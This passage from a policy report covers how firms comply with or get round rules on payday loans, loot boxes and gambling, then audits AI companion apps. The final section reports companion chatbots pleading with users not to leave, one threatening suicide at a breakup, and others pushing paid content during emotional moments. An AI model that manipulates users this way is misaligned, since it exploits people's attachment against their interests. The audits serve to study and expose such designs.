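The provisions may still have some effect. In December 2025 lenders complained that the unenforced rule was limiting customers' "payment flexibility" (Clark, 2025, *CFPB Urged to Eliminate Payday Lending Rule*). Lenders who want a rule repealed have reason to exaggerate its burden, and lenders in Austin and Dallas ignored local rules until the cities enforced them. But a national lender might comply because a future CFPB could enforce the provisions.

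That possibility would disappear if the CFPB repealed them. Its July 2026 agenda included a proposal to reconsider the remaining provisions. *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (National Law Review, 2026) described the proposal as deregulatory. To restore the withdrawal limit after a repeal, the CFPB would have to write a new rule and probably defend it in court.

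## Compliance checks on loot box rules

Outsiders can rarely see whether a payday lender obeys a rule that the regulator has stopped enforcing, but anyone can download a game and check whether it follows the rules on loot boxes. Researchers play a country's highest-grossing games, usually the top 100 on the iPhone, and record whether each one obeys the rule.

Xiao and Lund (2025) report the most thorough of these checks in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*. They spent an hour on each game, skipping the story to reach the shop, taking screenshots of every loot box and giving their age as 17 whenever a game asked. They estimate that an hour is enough to find at least 80 per cent of the games that sell loot boxes.

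These checks measure whether firms obey the rules, not whether players are harmed, because the researchers never observe players. Full compliance therefore doesn't show that a rule works, and even a rule that few firms obey may protect those firms' customers. The results also depend on what counts as a loot box. Xiao and Lund had to count *Minecraft* as a game with loot boxes because players can buy a game world whose monsters drop random rewards, which met the industry's own loose definition. Leon Xiao, a legal scholar, wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the checks and has also filed complaints against publishers, so a repeat by an unconnected team would be valuable.

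### Belgium's ban

In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling under a 1999 law. The law's definition requires a game, a stake, a possible win or loss, and some element of chance. *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) applied this definition to four well-known games.

In the football game *FIFA 18*, players bought points with real money and spent them on packs of footballers, so there was a stake. A strong footballer helped them win matches, while a duplicate was useless, so a pack could be a win or a loss. Players also couldn't predict what a pack contained. The prize did not have to be worth money, and costumes in the shooting game *Overwatch* counted because players valued them. *Star Wars Battlefront II* was legal only because its publisher, Electronic Arts, had removed the paid boxes before the official launch, which left no stake.

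Firms that kept selling loot boxes in Belgium risked fines of up to €800,000 and prison sentences of up to five years. They could not apply for a licence either, because no Belgian gambling licence covers loot boxes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *New loot box gambling regulations 2023*. Several publishers changed their games, but Xiao's *Breaking Ban* found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes in mid-2022. That is close to the rate in Western countries without a ban.

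The 82 per cent figure means that a Belgian choosing from the most lucrative games would still find loot boxes in most of them. It is not the share of firms that ignored the ban. If 20 of the top 100 games left Belgium to comply and 20 others with loot boxes took their places, the percentage would not fall, even though 20 firms had obeyed.

The main reason was a lack of enforcement. After the study appeared, Belgium's justice minister blamed a shortage of funds and the difficulty of monitoring more than a million games on Apple's App Store alone (Xiao and Denoo, 2023, *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?*). Two games did block purchases from Belgian internet addresses, but players could get round this with a VPN.

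Making app stores responsible would give the regulator a few large firms to supervise instead of thousands of small ones. Belgian law prohibits anyone from facilitating gambling that they know is illegal. A player who had spent €67,813 on loot boxes in ten months sued Apple for hosting the game that sold them. In January 2025 a court in Antwerp found that the boxes were illegal and that Apple had facilitated them (Taylor Wessing, 2025). However, EU law generally protects platforms from liability for what others post, so the court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Apple lost that protection by knowing in general that Belgium considered loot boxes illegal. The parties then settled and the case ended without an answer, according to Xiao's research log, *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

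Xiao also argues that the ban rewarded disobedience, because games that kept their loot boxes could replace those that withdrew. Firms that left gave up their Belgian sales, but it is less clear whether their rivals gained. One reviewer pointed out, in the peer review published with *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* (Karhulahti, 2022), that a game rises in the rankings when a competitor leaves, even if it gains no players.

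Karhulahti, who oversaw the review, questioned whether the ban had failed. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has risen from 35 to 60 per cent. But an unenforced rule should work less well on publishers, who lose money by removing loot boxes, than on cyclists, who benefit from wearing helmets. Publicity may work better, since *Roblox* and *Empires & Puzzles* restricted purchases in Belgium within two months of the study's release, according to Xiao in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*.

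In September 2022 the Gaming Commission suggested allowing some loot boxes under set conditions, and in December 2024 it concluded that a ban was "not desirable".

### The Dutch FIFA case

The Dutch gambling regulator also fined Electronic Arts over its FIFA packs, but the country's highest administrative court overturned the fine in 2022. Dutch law treats a game as gambling only if players cannot have a predominant influence on the result. The court decided that opening packs was part of a larger football game, which depends mainly on skill, rather than a separate game.

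Belgian law led to the opposite result for the same kind of product. It covers even games in which chance plays only a secondary part, and Naessens treated buying and opening a box as a separate game. Under the Dutch approach, a publisher can avoid gambling law by placing random purchases inside a game of skill. The Belgian approach prevents this, but it made so many games illegal that the regulator could not keep up. A court considering the card draws in a companion app such as Linky would also have to choose between judging the draw and judging the whole app.

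### Disclosing the odds

Many governments have chosen a milder rule that lets firms sell loot boxes if they publish the odds. China has required this by law since 2017, according to the law firm CMS, and South Korea has done so since March 2024. Elsewhere, players depend mostly on app stores' rules. Apple has required games to publish odds since 2019 or earlier, but it keeps a share of what players spend, so removing a popular game would cost it money.

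The table compares four checks of top-grossing iPhone games. The figures for China come from *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues), those for Britain in 2021 from *What are the odds?*, those for South Korea from *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025), and those for Britain in 2024 from Xiao and Lund. "Easy to find" means the game displayed the odds automatically or put them behind a button that mentioned probabilities.

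| Check | Source of the duty | Games with loot boxes that disclosed odds | Odds easy to find in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Law | 95.6% | 12.1% |
| Britain, 2021 | Apple's rules | 64.0% | 6.7% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Law | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| Britain, July 2024 sample | Apple's rules and industry principles | 63.0% | 12.3% |

Most games disclosed some odds, but few made them easy to find. In South Korea, games most often put the odds behind a small generic symbol, such as a question mark, with nothing to show that it led to them. In one baseball game, players had to leave the shop and look through the options menu. A firm can therefore comply with a disclosure rule even if few of its customers see the odds.

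Disclosure was more common in the two countries that require it by law, but this doesn't prove that the laws caused the difference. South Korea's industry had run its own disclosure scheme since 2017 and reported compliance of over 90 per cent, which is higher than the rate found after the law took effect. Lenient industry checks are a more likely explanation than a real fall in compliance, but no researcher used the same method before and after the law.

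The checks also differed in how many loot boxes they covered. Xiao and Park examined only the first box they found in each game. Xiao and Lund looked at every box they could find in an hour and counted a game as compliant if any of them disclosed its odds. When they required disclosure for every box, the British rate fell from 63 to 8.6 per cent. South Korea's rate might also fall under that stricter test.

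South Korea's clearest advantage is that a public body checks for violations. In the law's first 100 days, the Game Rating and Administration Committee reviewed 1,255 cases and requested 266 corrections, of which firms made 185. The ministry issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases, all involving overseas firms, and none of the firms had complied by the time the committee reported. Because the maximum fine for ignoring an order is only about $14,500, the committee planned to ask Apple and Google to remove noncompliant games from their Korean stores.

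Compliance checks cannot easily detect false odds. To test a stated chance of one in 1,000, a researcher would need to buy many thousands of boxes. Regulators can demand internal records instead. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, one of the country's largest game companies, about $8.9 million after company documents revealed that it had deliberately published incorrect odds in *Maple Story*.

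Since August 2025, firms that break South Korea's disclosure rules have faced punitive damages, according to Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026). A bill introduced in December 2025 would also let regulators impose an immediate penalty of up to 3 per cent of annual sales or about $700,000. KoreaGameDesk reports that 95 per cent of violations now end with a request to correct the problem.

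The law also fails to cover some paid loot boxes. If players win a loot box in a dungeon they paid to enter, the game need not publish the box's odds under the committee's guidance, provided players can also enter for free a limited number of times. Xiao and Park object that this encourages firms to hide paid boxes behind more complicated purchases.

### Do the odds change what people spend?

There is little evidence that publishing odds reduces spending. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, a survey of Chinese players, 19.3 per cent of buyers who had seen the odds said they bought fewer boxes as a result. Xiao and Park report that about 10 per cent of Chinese players said they spent more, while most reported no change. These figures are self-reported and do not show how total spending changed. It could have risen if the increases, though made by fewer players, were large enough to outweigh the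 cuts.

A percentage may also be the wrong information to give. Electronic Arts told British players of *EA Sports FC 24* that their chance of getting certain rewards was "<1%", while South Korean law made it publish more exact figures, such as 0.045 per cent. A player who assumes that the chance is just under 1 per cent would expect to need about 100 packs. At 0.045 per cent, the average is about 2,200 packs, which would cost about €2,200 if each pack cost €1. Few players will work that out in the middle of a game. In Bertrand and Morse's payday loan experiment, the message with the clearest effect stated the total cost in dollars. Nobody seems to have tested a similar message on loot boxes.

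Some games guarantee a reward after a set number of purchases, so its maximum cost can be calculated. If a player is certain to get a character by the 90th box and each box costs €2, the character costs at most €180. South Korea requires firms to explain these guarantees in detail. Of the 47 games in Xiao and Park's sample that mentioned a guarantee, only 12 gave all the required information.

### Britain's industry principles

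In July 2022 the British government decided to let the games industry regulate itself before considering legislation. A year later Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles and gave firms until 18 July 2024 to adopt them. Xiao and Lund checked whether the top 100 iPhone games from January 2024 complied with three of the principles, then did the same for the top 100 from July. Just over 80 games in each sample sold loot boxes.

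| Principle | January sample | July sample |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s need a parent's consent to buy loot boxes | 0–9.8% | 0–12.5% |
| The store page discloses that the game has loot boxes | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| The game gives odds for every loot box | 13.3% | 8.6% |

No game asked for a parent's explicit consent to buy a loot box. The upper figures in the first row include games that would not admit a player who said they were 17. Some of these games were easy to get into. *Coin Master* showed a screen asking players to confirm that they were over 18, with "Confirm" as the only button.

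Ukie rejected this test because it ignored Apple's "Ask to Buy" setting, which lets parents approve every purchase. Xiao and Lund reply that parents would usually see only a request to buy game currency, and would not know that the child planned to spend it on loot boxes. This is a weakness in the setting, but the principle asks firms to provide controls that are easy to "activate", which suggests that it refers to settings parents switch on themselves. The figure of zero therefore depends on a disputed reading of the principle.

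The other two results are harder to dispute. Three-quarters of the games did not disclose loot boxes on their store pages, although a firm only has to edit a few lines of text to do this. The games that did disclose them placed the information where players had to tap "more" to see it. Electronic Arts, Activision Blizzard King and other firms broke some of the principles despite belonging to the group that designed them, so ignorance of the rules is not a good excuse.

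In June 2024, Xiao sent Ukie and the government a list of the 81 games that broke the disclosure rules, with evidence. All of them were still on sale after the deadline. Of the 72 that had failed to disclose loot boxes on their store pages and still sold them, 11 had added the disclosure. Of the 70 that had left out odds and still sold loot boxes, none had added all the missing odds. Ukie had threatened "severe fines" and removal from app stores, but it cannot impose either. In a response that mobilegamer.biz published, Ukie said that it was "not a regulator" and criticised Xiao's study for using a narrow sample from a single platform.

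Outside pressure seems to have had more effect. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 previously studied games disclosed their loot boxes on the store page, compared with none of the 13 games studied for the first time. The second group is small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But in several cases a firm added the disclosure after Xiao complained to an advertising regulator, which suggests that many firms can comply easily once someone singles them out.

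### Age ratings and limits for minors

European and North American rating bodies introduced a warning label for games with loot boxes in 2020. Xiao (2023) found in *Beneath the label* that the warning was missing from 71 per cent of popular games with loot boxes on Google's store.

Since June 2026, PEGI, the European rating body, has rated new games with paid random items 16 by default. It began reclassifying existing games in October, according to Ask About Games' *Loot Boxes and Paid Random Items*. PEGI now gives a minimum rating of 7 to games that reward players for returning, and 12 to those that penalise them for staying away. In Britain and other countries that have written PEGI ratings into law, shops may not sell a game rated 16 to anyone under 16, according to Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them will be rated minimum PEGI 16*.

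Germany has used similar criteria since 2023, and about one in three affected games received a higher rating as a result, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). This figure shows that the German rating body is applying its criteria, but not whether fewer children buy loot boxes. PEGI's change may have little effect on iPhones, because Apple's British store used Apple's own ratings when Xiao and Lund checked it in 2024. It rated 22 of the games with loot boxes as suitable for children as young as four.

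In September 2024, Australia introduced a minimum rating of M for new games with paid loot boxes. This is only a recommendation that players be at least 15, so shops can still sell the games to younger children. Rules that cover only new games also take a long time to affect the market. Of the 83 games with loot boxes in Britain's top 100 in January 2024, 66 were still there six months later.

Other governments have restricted sales to minors directly. In 2025 the company behind *Genshin Impact* settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed not to sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. The settlement binds only that company. Brazil has banned loot boxes for minors, and the EU is considering a similar ban.

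These measures work only if a game can tell who is a minor. Of the 100 games in Xiao and Lund's July sample, 39 asked for the player's age, and all 39 relied on the player's own answer. Some let a player whose answer was rejected try again immediately. Only *Solitaire Grand Harvest* had a block that the researchers could not bypass without resetting the phone.

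## Case records of how firms got around the rules

Most publishers in Belgium could ignore the loot box ban, but firms that face stricter enforcement have more reason to look for ways around a rule. Regulators' notices, court rulings and investigations record how firms have done this, often in great detail, because lawyers on each side had to explain the product. These records do not show how common evasion is. A case is recorded only if someone noticed the product, objected to it and had the power to act, so the records leave out the best-hidden evasions and the firms that complied.

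### Roulette over the counter

The £2 stake limit on British fixed-odds betting terminals took effect on 1 April 2019. That week Betfred's shops offered a game in which two cyclists raced around a velodrome track marked with the numbers 1 to 36. The winning number was the one where the rear cyclist caught the one in front. Customers could also bet on colours, rows, columns and odd or even numbers, as in roulette, and stake up to £500, according to the BBC's *Bookmakers pull new games after Gambling Commission warning*. Paddy Power tried out a similar numbers game with a maximum stake of £100, the old limit on the terminals.

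The £2 limit applied to machines. Racing Post's *Bookmakers threatened with action after new games 'undermine' FOBT stake cut* reports that Betfred called its game an over-the-counter bet because customers filled in a betting slip and handed it to staff. Regulus Partners, a gambling consultancy, argued in SBC News that the games had probably passed the firms' legal checks. British rules on "betting on virtual events", under which the terminals had also started out, gave firms wide latitude to treat a random number game as a bet if it had sporting graphics and staff took the money.

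Betfred also pointed out that its staff could talk to customers as they bet, and a paper slip does slow people down. But one £500 bet stakes as much as 250 machine spins at £2, which would take more than four hours at one spin a minute.

The Commission's chief executive had written to bookmakers the weekend before to warn them not to get around the limit. On Tuesday the regulator told them to withdraw the games. In *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers* (2019), the Gambling Commission announced that it might investigate the senior staff responsible and any other product outside "the spirit and intention of the new rules". Betfred removed its game at 10.30 that morning and Paddy Power said its trial had ended within 24 hours, before anyone had settled whether the games were legal. A third firm, which Racing Post understood to be William Hill, dropped a planned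 launch.

### Skill machines and free coins

Some American firms kept products like these on sale for more than a decade by contesting the definition of gambling. Pennsylvania's courts look for three elements: payment to play, a result determined by chance rather than skill, and a reward. Under a 1983 test, a machine is not a gambling device if skill is the predominant factor in the result.

*In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices* (Wecht, 2026), the opinion of the state's Supreme Court, describes a machine built around that test. It looks like a slot machine. The player stakes between 8 cents and $4, three virtual reels spin, and chance decides whether the symbols can form a winning line. After a losing spin, the player can open a memory game called "Follow Me", in which coloured dots flash in an order that the player must repeat. The game has 25 rounds, each one step longer than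 the last, and success pays 105 per cent of the stake, so in principle a player with a good memory and enough patience never loses.

Players gain very little from being that patient. The state says the test takes about 12 minutes, while a spin takes seconds. A player who loses a $4 spin and then passes the test gets $4.20 back, a profit of 20 cents, so an hour of perfect play earns $1. The machine also rounds payouts down to the nearest dollar, so someone who put in $4 and cashed out after one success would get back only $4.

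The state's lawyers told the court that "'Follow Me' isn't there for the players; it's there for the lawyers." The businesses replied that people have paid to play Simon, a similar memory toy, for nearly fifty years, and that the state had not shown how customers use the machines. The trial court thought actual use was irrelevant. In its view, the machine was a game of skill because a player could win every time.

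A county court had accepted the same argument in 2014, and the industry used that ruling to assure bars and shops that the machines were legal. In 2017 legislators added "skill slot machines" to the legal definition of a slot machine, which should have made the memory test pointless. But according to the law firm Duane Morris, an appeal court decided two years later that the gambling act covered only legal devices in licensed establishments. A machine without a licence could therefore fall outside the gambling regulator's authority.

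The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2026 and suspended its order for 120 days to give businesses and legislators time to respond. By then the state had about 70,000 of the machines (The Express, 2026, *The legislature didn’t act on skill games*). Pace-O-Matic, the company behind the software, planned to disable its terminals instead of removing them, but the state police announced that they could seize switched-off machines too (Tupikova, 2026, *Pennsylvania Police Say Switched-Off Skill Games Can Still Be Seized*). Tens of thousands of machines went offline in October as the suspension ended (Marquez, 2026, *Day of reckoning comes for Pennsylvania skill games as legislation deadline expires*).

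Sweepstakes casinos get around a different element, the payment. A customer buys a package of "gold coins" and receives "sweeps coins" with it, supposedly for free. The customer can gamble the sweeps coins on slots and exchange winnings for cash. New York's attorney general investigated VGW, which runs Chumba Casino and two other sites, and found that players received about one sweeps coin per dollar spent, according to Gaming Intelligence. A $20 package therefore worked much like $20 of casino chips.

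VGW offered online gambling in New York from 2012 until June 2025, when the attorney general sent cease-and-desist letters to 26 sweepstakes sites (Legal Sports Report, *New York AG ‘Stops Online Sweepstakes’ With 26 Cease And Desists*). In September 2026, VGW agreed to pay $8 million and to refund the value of remaining coins to customers who ask (Madore 2026, *Attorney General Letitia James says VGW to pay $8M*). The $8 million comes to roughly $600,000 for each of the 13 years. The attorney general did not disclose how much VGW took from New Yorkers, so outsiders cannot tell whether getting around the rules was still profitable.

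Other states have had to act separately. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office (2025) listed many sweepstakes casinos that agreed to comply with its letters. Louisiana's ban took effect in August 2026. In Pennsylvania, a proposed ban lapsed on 30 November without a hearing, according to ReadWrite's *Pennsylvania's sweepstakes casino ban dies without a hearing* (2026).

### Another licence or another jurisdiction

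Payday lenders could often get around a new rule by making the same loan under a different law. Ohio's Short-Term Loan Act of 2008 capped interest at 28 per cent a year. Lenders responded by taking out licences under older statutes, including one meant for mortgage lenders. One lender charged Rodney Scott about $45 to borrow $500 for two weeks, when interest at the capped rate would have been about $5.40. In *Ohio Neighborhood Finance v. Scott* (2014), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the mortgage statute allowed the loan. One justice remarked that no lender was subject to the 2008 act. In 2018 legislators passed a replacement that limited the use of other licences for such loans, and it took full effect in 2019.

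In Texas, payday lenders registered as credit service organisations, a category created for firms that help people get credit or repair their credit records. The payday firm arranges a loan from another company at no more than 10 per cent annual interest and charges its own fee, which state law does not cap. On a two-week loan of $400, the interest is about $1.50, but the interest and fee together usually come to around $80. The Austin and Dallas ordinances reduced lending partly because they regulated the firms arranging the loans, whatever those firms called their charges.

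A lender can avoid state limits on interest rates by working with a bank. US federal law generally lets a bank charge customers in other states the interest rate that its home state allows. A lender can therefore find a bank in a state without a cap, have it issue the loans, and buy most of each loan a few days later. Federal regulators pushed banks out of payday partnerships in the early 2000s, but similar partnerships returned with online instalment loans.

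Other lenders worked with Native American tribes, whose sovereign status generally protects tribal businesses from lawsuits by states. Prosecutors said that Scott Tucker, who ran a large online payday business from Kansas, paid his tribal partners about 1 per cent of revenue. In 2018 a court sentenced him to more than 16 years in prison. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court threw out an award of nearly $1.3 billion against him and his companies, because the statute the Federal Trade Commission had relied on did not authorise it.

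Some states now treat whoever holds the "predominant economic interest" in a loan as the lender. If a bank keeps 5 per cent of each loan and a partner company buys the other 95 per cent, the company counts as the lender and the state's cap applies. Georgia adopted such a test in 2004, and Illinois included one in its 2021 cap. The test covers arrangements like Tucker's, in which the nominal lender contributes little beyond its legal status. But a company can respond by leaving more of the loan with the bank and collecting its own income as service fees, so a good test has to count those fees. Federal regulators can also undermine the test. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a rule that would have treated a bank as the lender if the contract named it as the lender. Congress cancelled the rule the following year.

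Online casinos used foreign licences in a similar way. For example, until 2014 an operator in Gibraltar could serve British customers without a British licence. Britain then began to require a licence from any operator with customers in the country, wherever the firm was based. The change brought established firms under British rules because they wanted to keep advertising to British customers, but it had much less effect on firms that never intended to operate legally.

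### Moving the moment of chance

Selling loot boxes for game currency would get around a rule that covered only direct cash purchases. Belgium's regulator closed this loophole from the start by including boxes that players can buy with real money "directly or indirectly", according to Simmons & Simmons.

Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike*, tried several other designs. In 2018 the Dutch regulator gave publishers until 20 June to change their games or risk a fine of up to €830,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, KitGuru reported. Valve first stopped Dutch players from trading items, so they could no longer sell what they won. It later restored trading and instead blocked players in the Netherlands and Belgium from buying loot boxes (PCGamesInsider.biz's *Dutch and Belgian CS:GO players can trade again*). In *Dota 2*, another of its games, Valve began showing Dutch players what the next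 box contained before they paid.

Valve introduced a similar design, called the "X-ray scanner", for *Counter-Strike* players in France in 2019 and in Germany in March 2026. A player puts a box into the scanner and sees the item inside, then decides whether to buy the key that releases it. The purchase itself no longer involves chance, but the player cannot scan another box until they have claimed the item from the last one.

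This condition preserves most of the original gamble. Suppose one box in 400 contains a rare knife and each key costs €2. A player who buys boxes blindly needs 400 keys on average to get a knife, or €800. With the scanner, the player sees each item before paying but must buy the unwanted ones to reach the next, so the average is still 400 keys. Each payment now buys a known item and a look at the next one.

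The scanner gives players some protection because someone who sees a dull item can stop without paying for it, whereas a buyer of an ordinary box finds out only after paying. It also slows purchases, since players in the Netherlands could no longer buy several boxes at once, according to PC Gamer's *Dota 2 players in the Netherlands*. Valve's records would show whether French players spend less as a result. PC Gamer's *Counter-Strike's 'X-ray scanner' for loot containers is coming to Germany* describes the scanner as an attempt to satisfy the letter of the law. That is an inference about motive, because Valve gave no reason for either launch, and France had made no major decision on loot boxes when the scanner first appeared, according to PCGamesInsider.biz.

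A later design, the Genesis Terminal, departs further from the loot box. Players can receive a terminal as a free weekly drop or buy one from another player. A character then offers them a weapon design, and they can refuse it and see up to four more, one at a time, TheGamer reports. They pay only for a design they accept, so they can see the next offer without buying the current one. They still don't know what the next offer will be, and prices can still be high, with one design costing $1,587. The terminal would therefore fall outside a rule against blind purchases, though a rule against variable rewards might cover it.

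In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve over its ordinary loot boxes under the state constitution's ban on gambling and two sections of state criminal law, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A win for the state would not settle whether a scanner or a terminal is legal there.

### Why some repairs took days and others took years

| Product | How it escaped the rule | How long it lasted | What ended it |
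|---|---|---|---|
| British roulette-style games | Staff took the bets, so no machine was involved | A day or two | A warning from the licensing regulator |
| Pennsylvania skill machines | Makers added a memory test | 2014 to 2026 | A Supreme Court ruling |
| VGW's casinos in New York | The firm called its coins free | 2012 to 2025 | A letter from the attorney general |
| Ohio payday loans | Lenders used other licences | 2008 to 2019 | A new statute |
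| *Counter-Strike* boxes in France | Players see the item before they pay | Since 2019 | Nothing so far |

The British bookmakers had the most to lose. Suppose a firm could earn £1 million a year from a lookalike game and £100 million from everything else its licence allows. A 2 per cent chance of losing the licence for a year would cost it £2 million on average, twice what it earns from the game. Regulus Partners thought the bookmakers' actual lookalike games would have added little to profits, so even a vague threat was enough. Pace-O-Matic had no Pennsylvania gambling licence to protect, and it kept earning income while the litigation continued.

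A duty to respect the purpose of a rule works well on firms in the bookmakers' position, but it means a company can read the rules carefully and still find out after launch that its product is unacceptable. Regulus Partners called the spirit of the law a "dangerous and complex place" for both firms and regulators. Requiring firms to consult the regulator before launching a borderline product would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also delay harmless products.

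A broad definition is of limited help. Pennsylvania's definition covered games of skill from 2017, but the Supreme Court did not enforce it until 2026. In Ohio the main problem was the wording of the 2008 act, which let payday lenders operate under other licences until the legislature changed the law. Britain also benefited from having one national regulator, whereas a sweepstakes casino that leaves New York can continue operating in another state.

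Delay makes a loophole harder to close, because people come to depend on the product. By 2026 Pennsylvania's bars and social clubs relied on income from skill machines, and many legislators wanted to tax the machines instead of removing them. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the industry campaigned to unseat Republican state senators, and that the chair of a political action committee that spent heavily on the campaign co-owned the skill-game supplier in one of the two court cases. In Britain, the lookalike games were gone before any shop could depend on them.

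States are now trying to pressure the businesses that unlicensed firms need. Oklahoma's sweepstakes ban, in force since 1 November 2026, exposes suppliers to felony charges, according to Tupikova's *Oklahoma's Sweepstakes Casino Ban Takes Effect on 1 November* (2026). ReadWrite's *Wyoming council backs felony sweepstakes casino ban* (2026) reports that a Wyoming bill would also cover payment and hosting companies. A payment company that serves thousands of lawful merchants has little reason to risk prosecution for one casino, so it may respond to a warning as quickly as Betfred did. Oklahoma's law is only a month old and Wyoming has not yet passed its bill, so it is too early to tell whether this works.

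## Audits of companion apps

Courts and regulators have produced far fewer records on companion chatbots than on slot machines or payday loans. Researchers have filled part of the gap by installing the apps and recording what appears on screen, interviewing users, and reading what users post online. Like the compliance checks on loot boxes, an audit can show that a feature exists, but not that it changes what users do or harms them.

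### Five popular apps, screen by screen

Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps in November 2025, using sources that included the Irish and British versions of Google's app store. They chose the five with the most users among those built around simulated relationships. One researcher recorded the screen while working through each app in three stages. The researcher first created an account and a character, then tried every free feature, and finally bought some in-app currency and a subscription, used the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also checked which notifications arrived during breaks of 4 and 25 hours.

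For the second and third stages, two team members marked up each recording separately and then met to reconcile their notes. They counted a design as a dark pattern if it benefited the firm at the user's expense, whether or not anyone had intended that. They also marked stereotyped or erotic content and features that made the character seem human.

| App | Dark patterns | Human-like features | Stereotyped or erotic content |
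|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 276 | 171 | 55 |

Of the 276 dark patterns, 87 concerned information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory, or a feature labelled free whose limits appear only in the small print. Another 100 concerned how the apps presented choices. Just over half of these made one option more prominent, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The remaining 89 fitted neither group and included pop-up adverts just before a screen the user wanted to see.

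Of the 171 human-like features, the largest group, 61, implied that the character had emotions, desires or bodily states. Another 46 presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for instance by suggesting they go out for coffee.

The number of dark patterns found is a poor way to rank the apps. A lopsided button counts as much as a slot-machine game, and an app with more screens gives researchers more to mark. The two markers disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, often about whether something was ordinary marketing or manipulation. The team applied its method only to companion apps, so it is unclear whether an average of 55 dark patterns per app is high compared with, say, mobile games. The examples are more useful to a regulator than the counts, although the apps may have changed in the year since the audit.

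### Rewards that users can predict

Apart from Linky's card draws and slot-machine games, most of the rewards in these apps are not variable. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky shows this reward on its subscription page, so users see the subscription offer whenever they collect it. The same three apps have levels that track the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level can unlock more "intimacy".

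BEUC, a European consumer group, and a law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, tested Replika and described how its levels work. Users earn points for every message, and more for longer and bolder ones. In Ferster and Skinner's terms, this is closer to feeding a pigeon after every peck than to a variable-ratio schedule, which feeds it after an unpredictable number of pecks. A ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals would therefore not cover Replika's levels or its daily currency.

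Messages from the character are harder to predict. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. A companion's memory can also surprise users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had told it days earlier, which made her feel that it cared. The timing of this reward is unpredictable, but one woman's account doesn't show that the surprise kept her chatting.

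### Easy to continue, hard to leave

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. Six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Claude, so a rule limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered those relationships.

Participants said their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question, which removed the natural stopping points in a conversation. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, compares such prompts to infinite scroll on social media.

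*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) classifies 37 dark patterns in companion apps and general chatbots. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes several of its examples. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had one button to keep chatting and another to say that the reminder had helped, but none for a user who wanted to stop for another reason. An app called Cute AI displayed a plea to stay when users tried to leave, with the options "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

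Other apps also make leaving unpleasant. When Rauh's team told Nomi that they were leaving, the character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss them, but HiWaifu's character made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away. Rauh's team sent each app only one such message, so these replies show what the apps can produce but not how often. Character.AI's screen for deleting an account warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon*. The firm wrote that screen, so it is better evidence of deliberate design than a generated reply.

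Chen and Hiniker report the most alarming case, in which a Character.AI character threatened to kill itself when a user tried to end their relationship. The relationship ended anyway, and she said she was scared to try another. A different user had created the character, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from a plan to keep a customer. Character.AI could still have prevented its system from making such threats.

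Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The term is useful because it covers behaviour that a list of buttons and menus would miss, such as a character that keeps asking for reassurance. But the chats don't support the claim that firms designed all of this behaviour to keep users, because a language model trained on romantic fiction could produce jealous lovers without being instructed to.

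Some apps add friction in order to sell its removal. One woman said that her companion would block her after an argument and that she had to win it back. She used up her free daily messages much faster during these arguments and then had to pay for more. Paying for more messages resembles rolling over a payday loan, because it keeps the relationship going without settling the problem. However, she owed nothing and could have waited until the next day, whereas a borrower who waits is in default.

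### Tests with vulnerable users

The tests published with BEUC ran for six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. The testers invented three users. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who wanted advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, talked to a therapist character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

Replika gradually became romantic with Mark even in its free "friend" mode. It charged for voice messages, selfies and sexual content, and promoted its paid version more insistently when conversations became emotional or sexual. Character.AI emailed Maya after periods of inactivity to bring her back, even though she had revealed that she was at risk. My AI refused to flirt with Anna, referred her to trusted adults and rarely mentioned its paid version.

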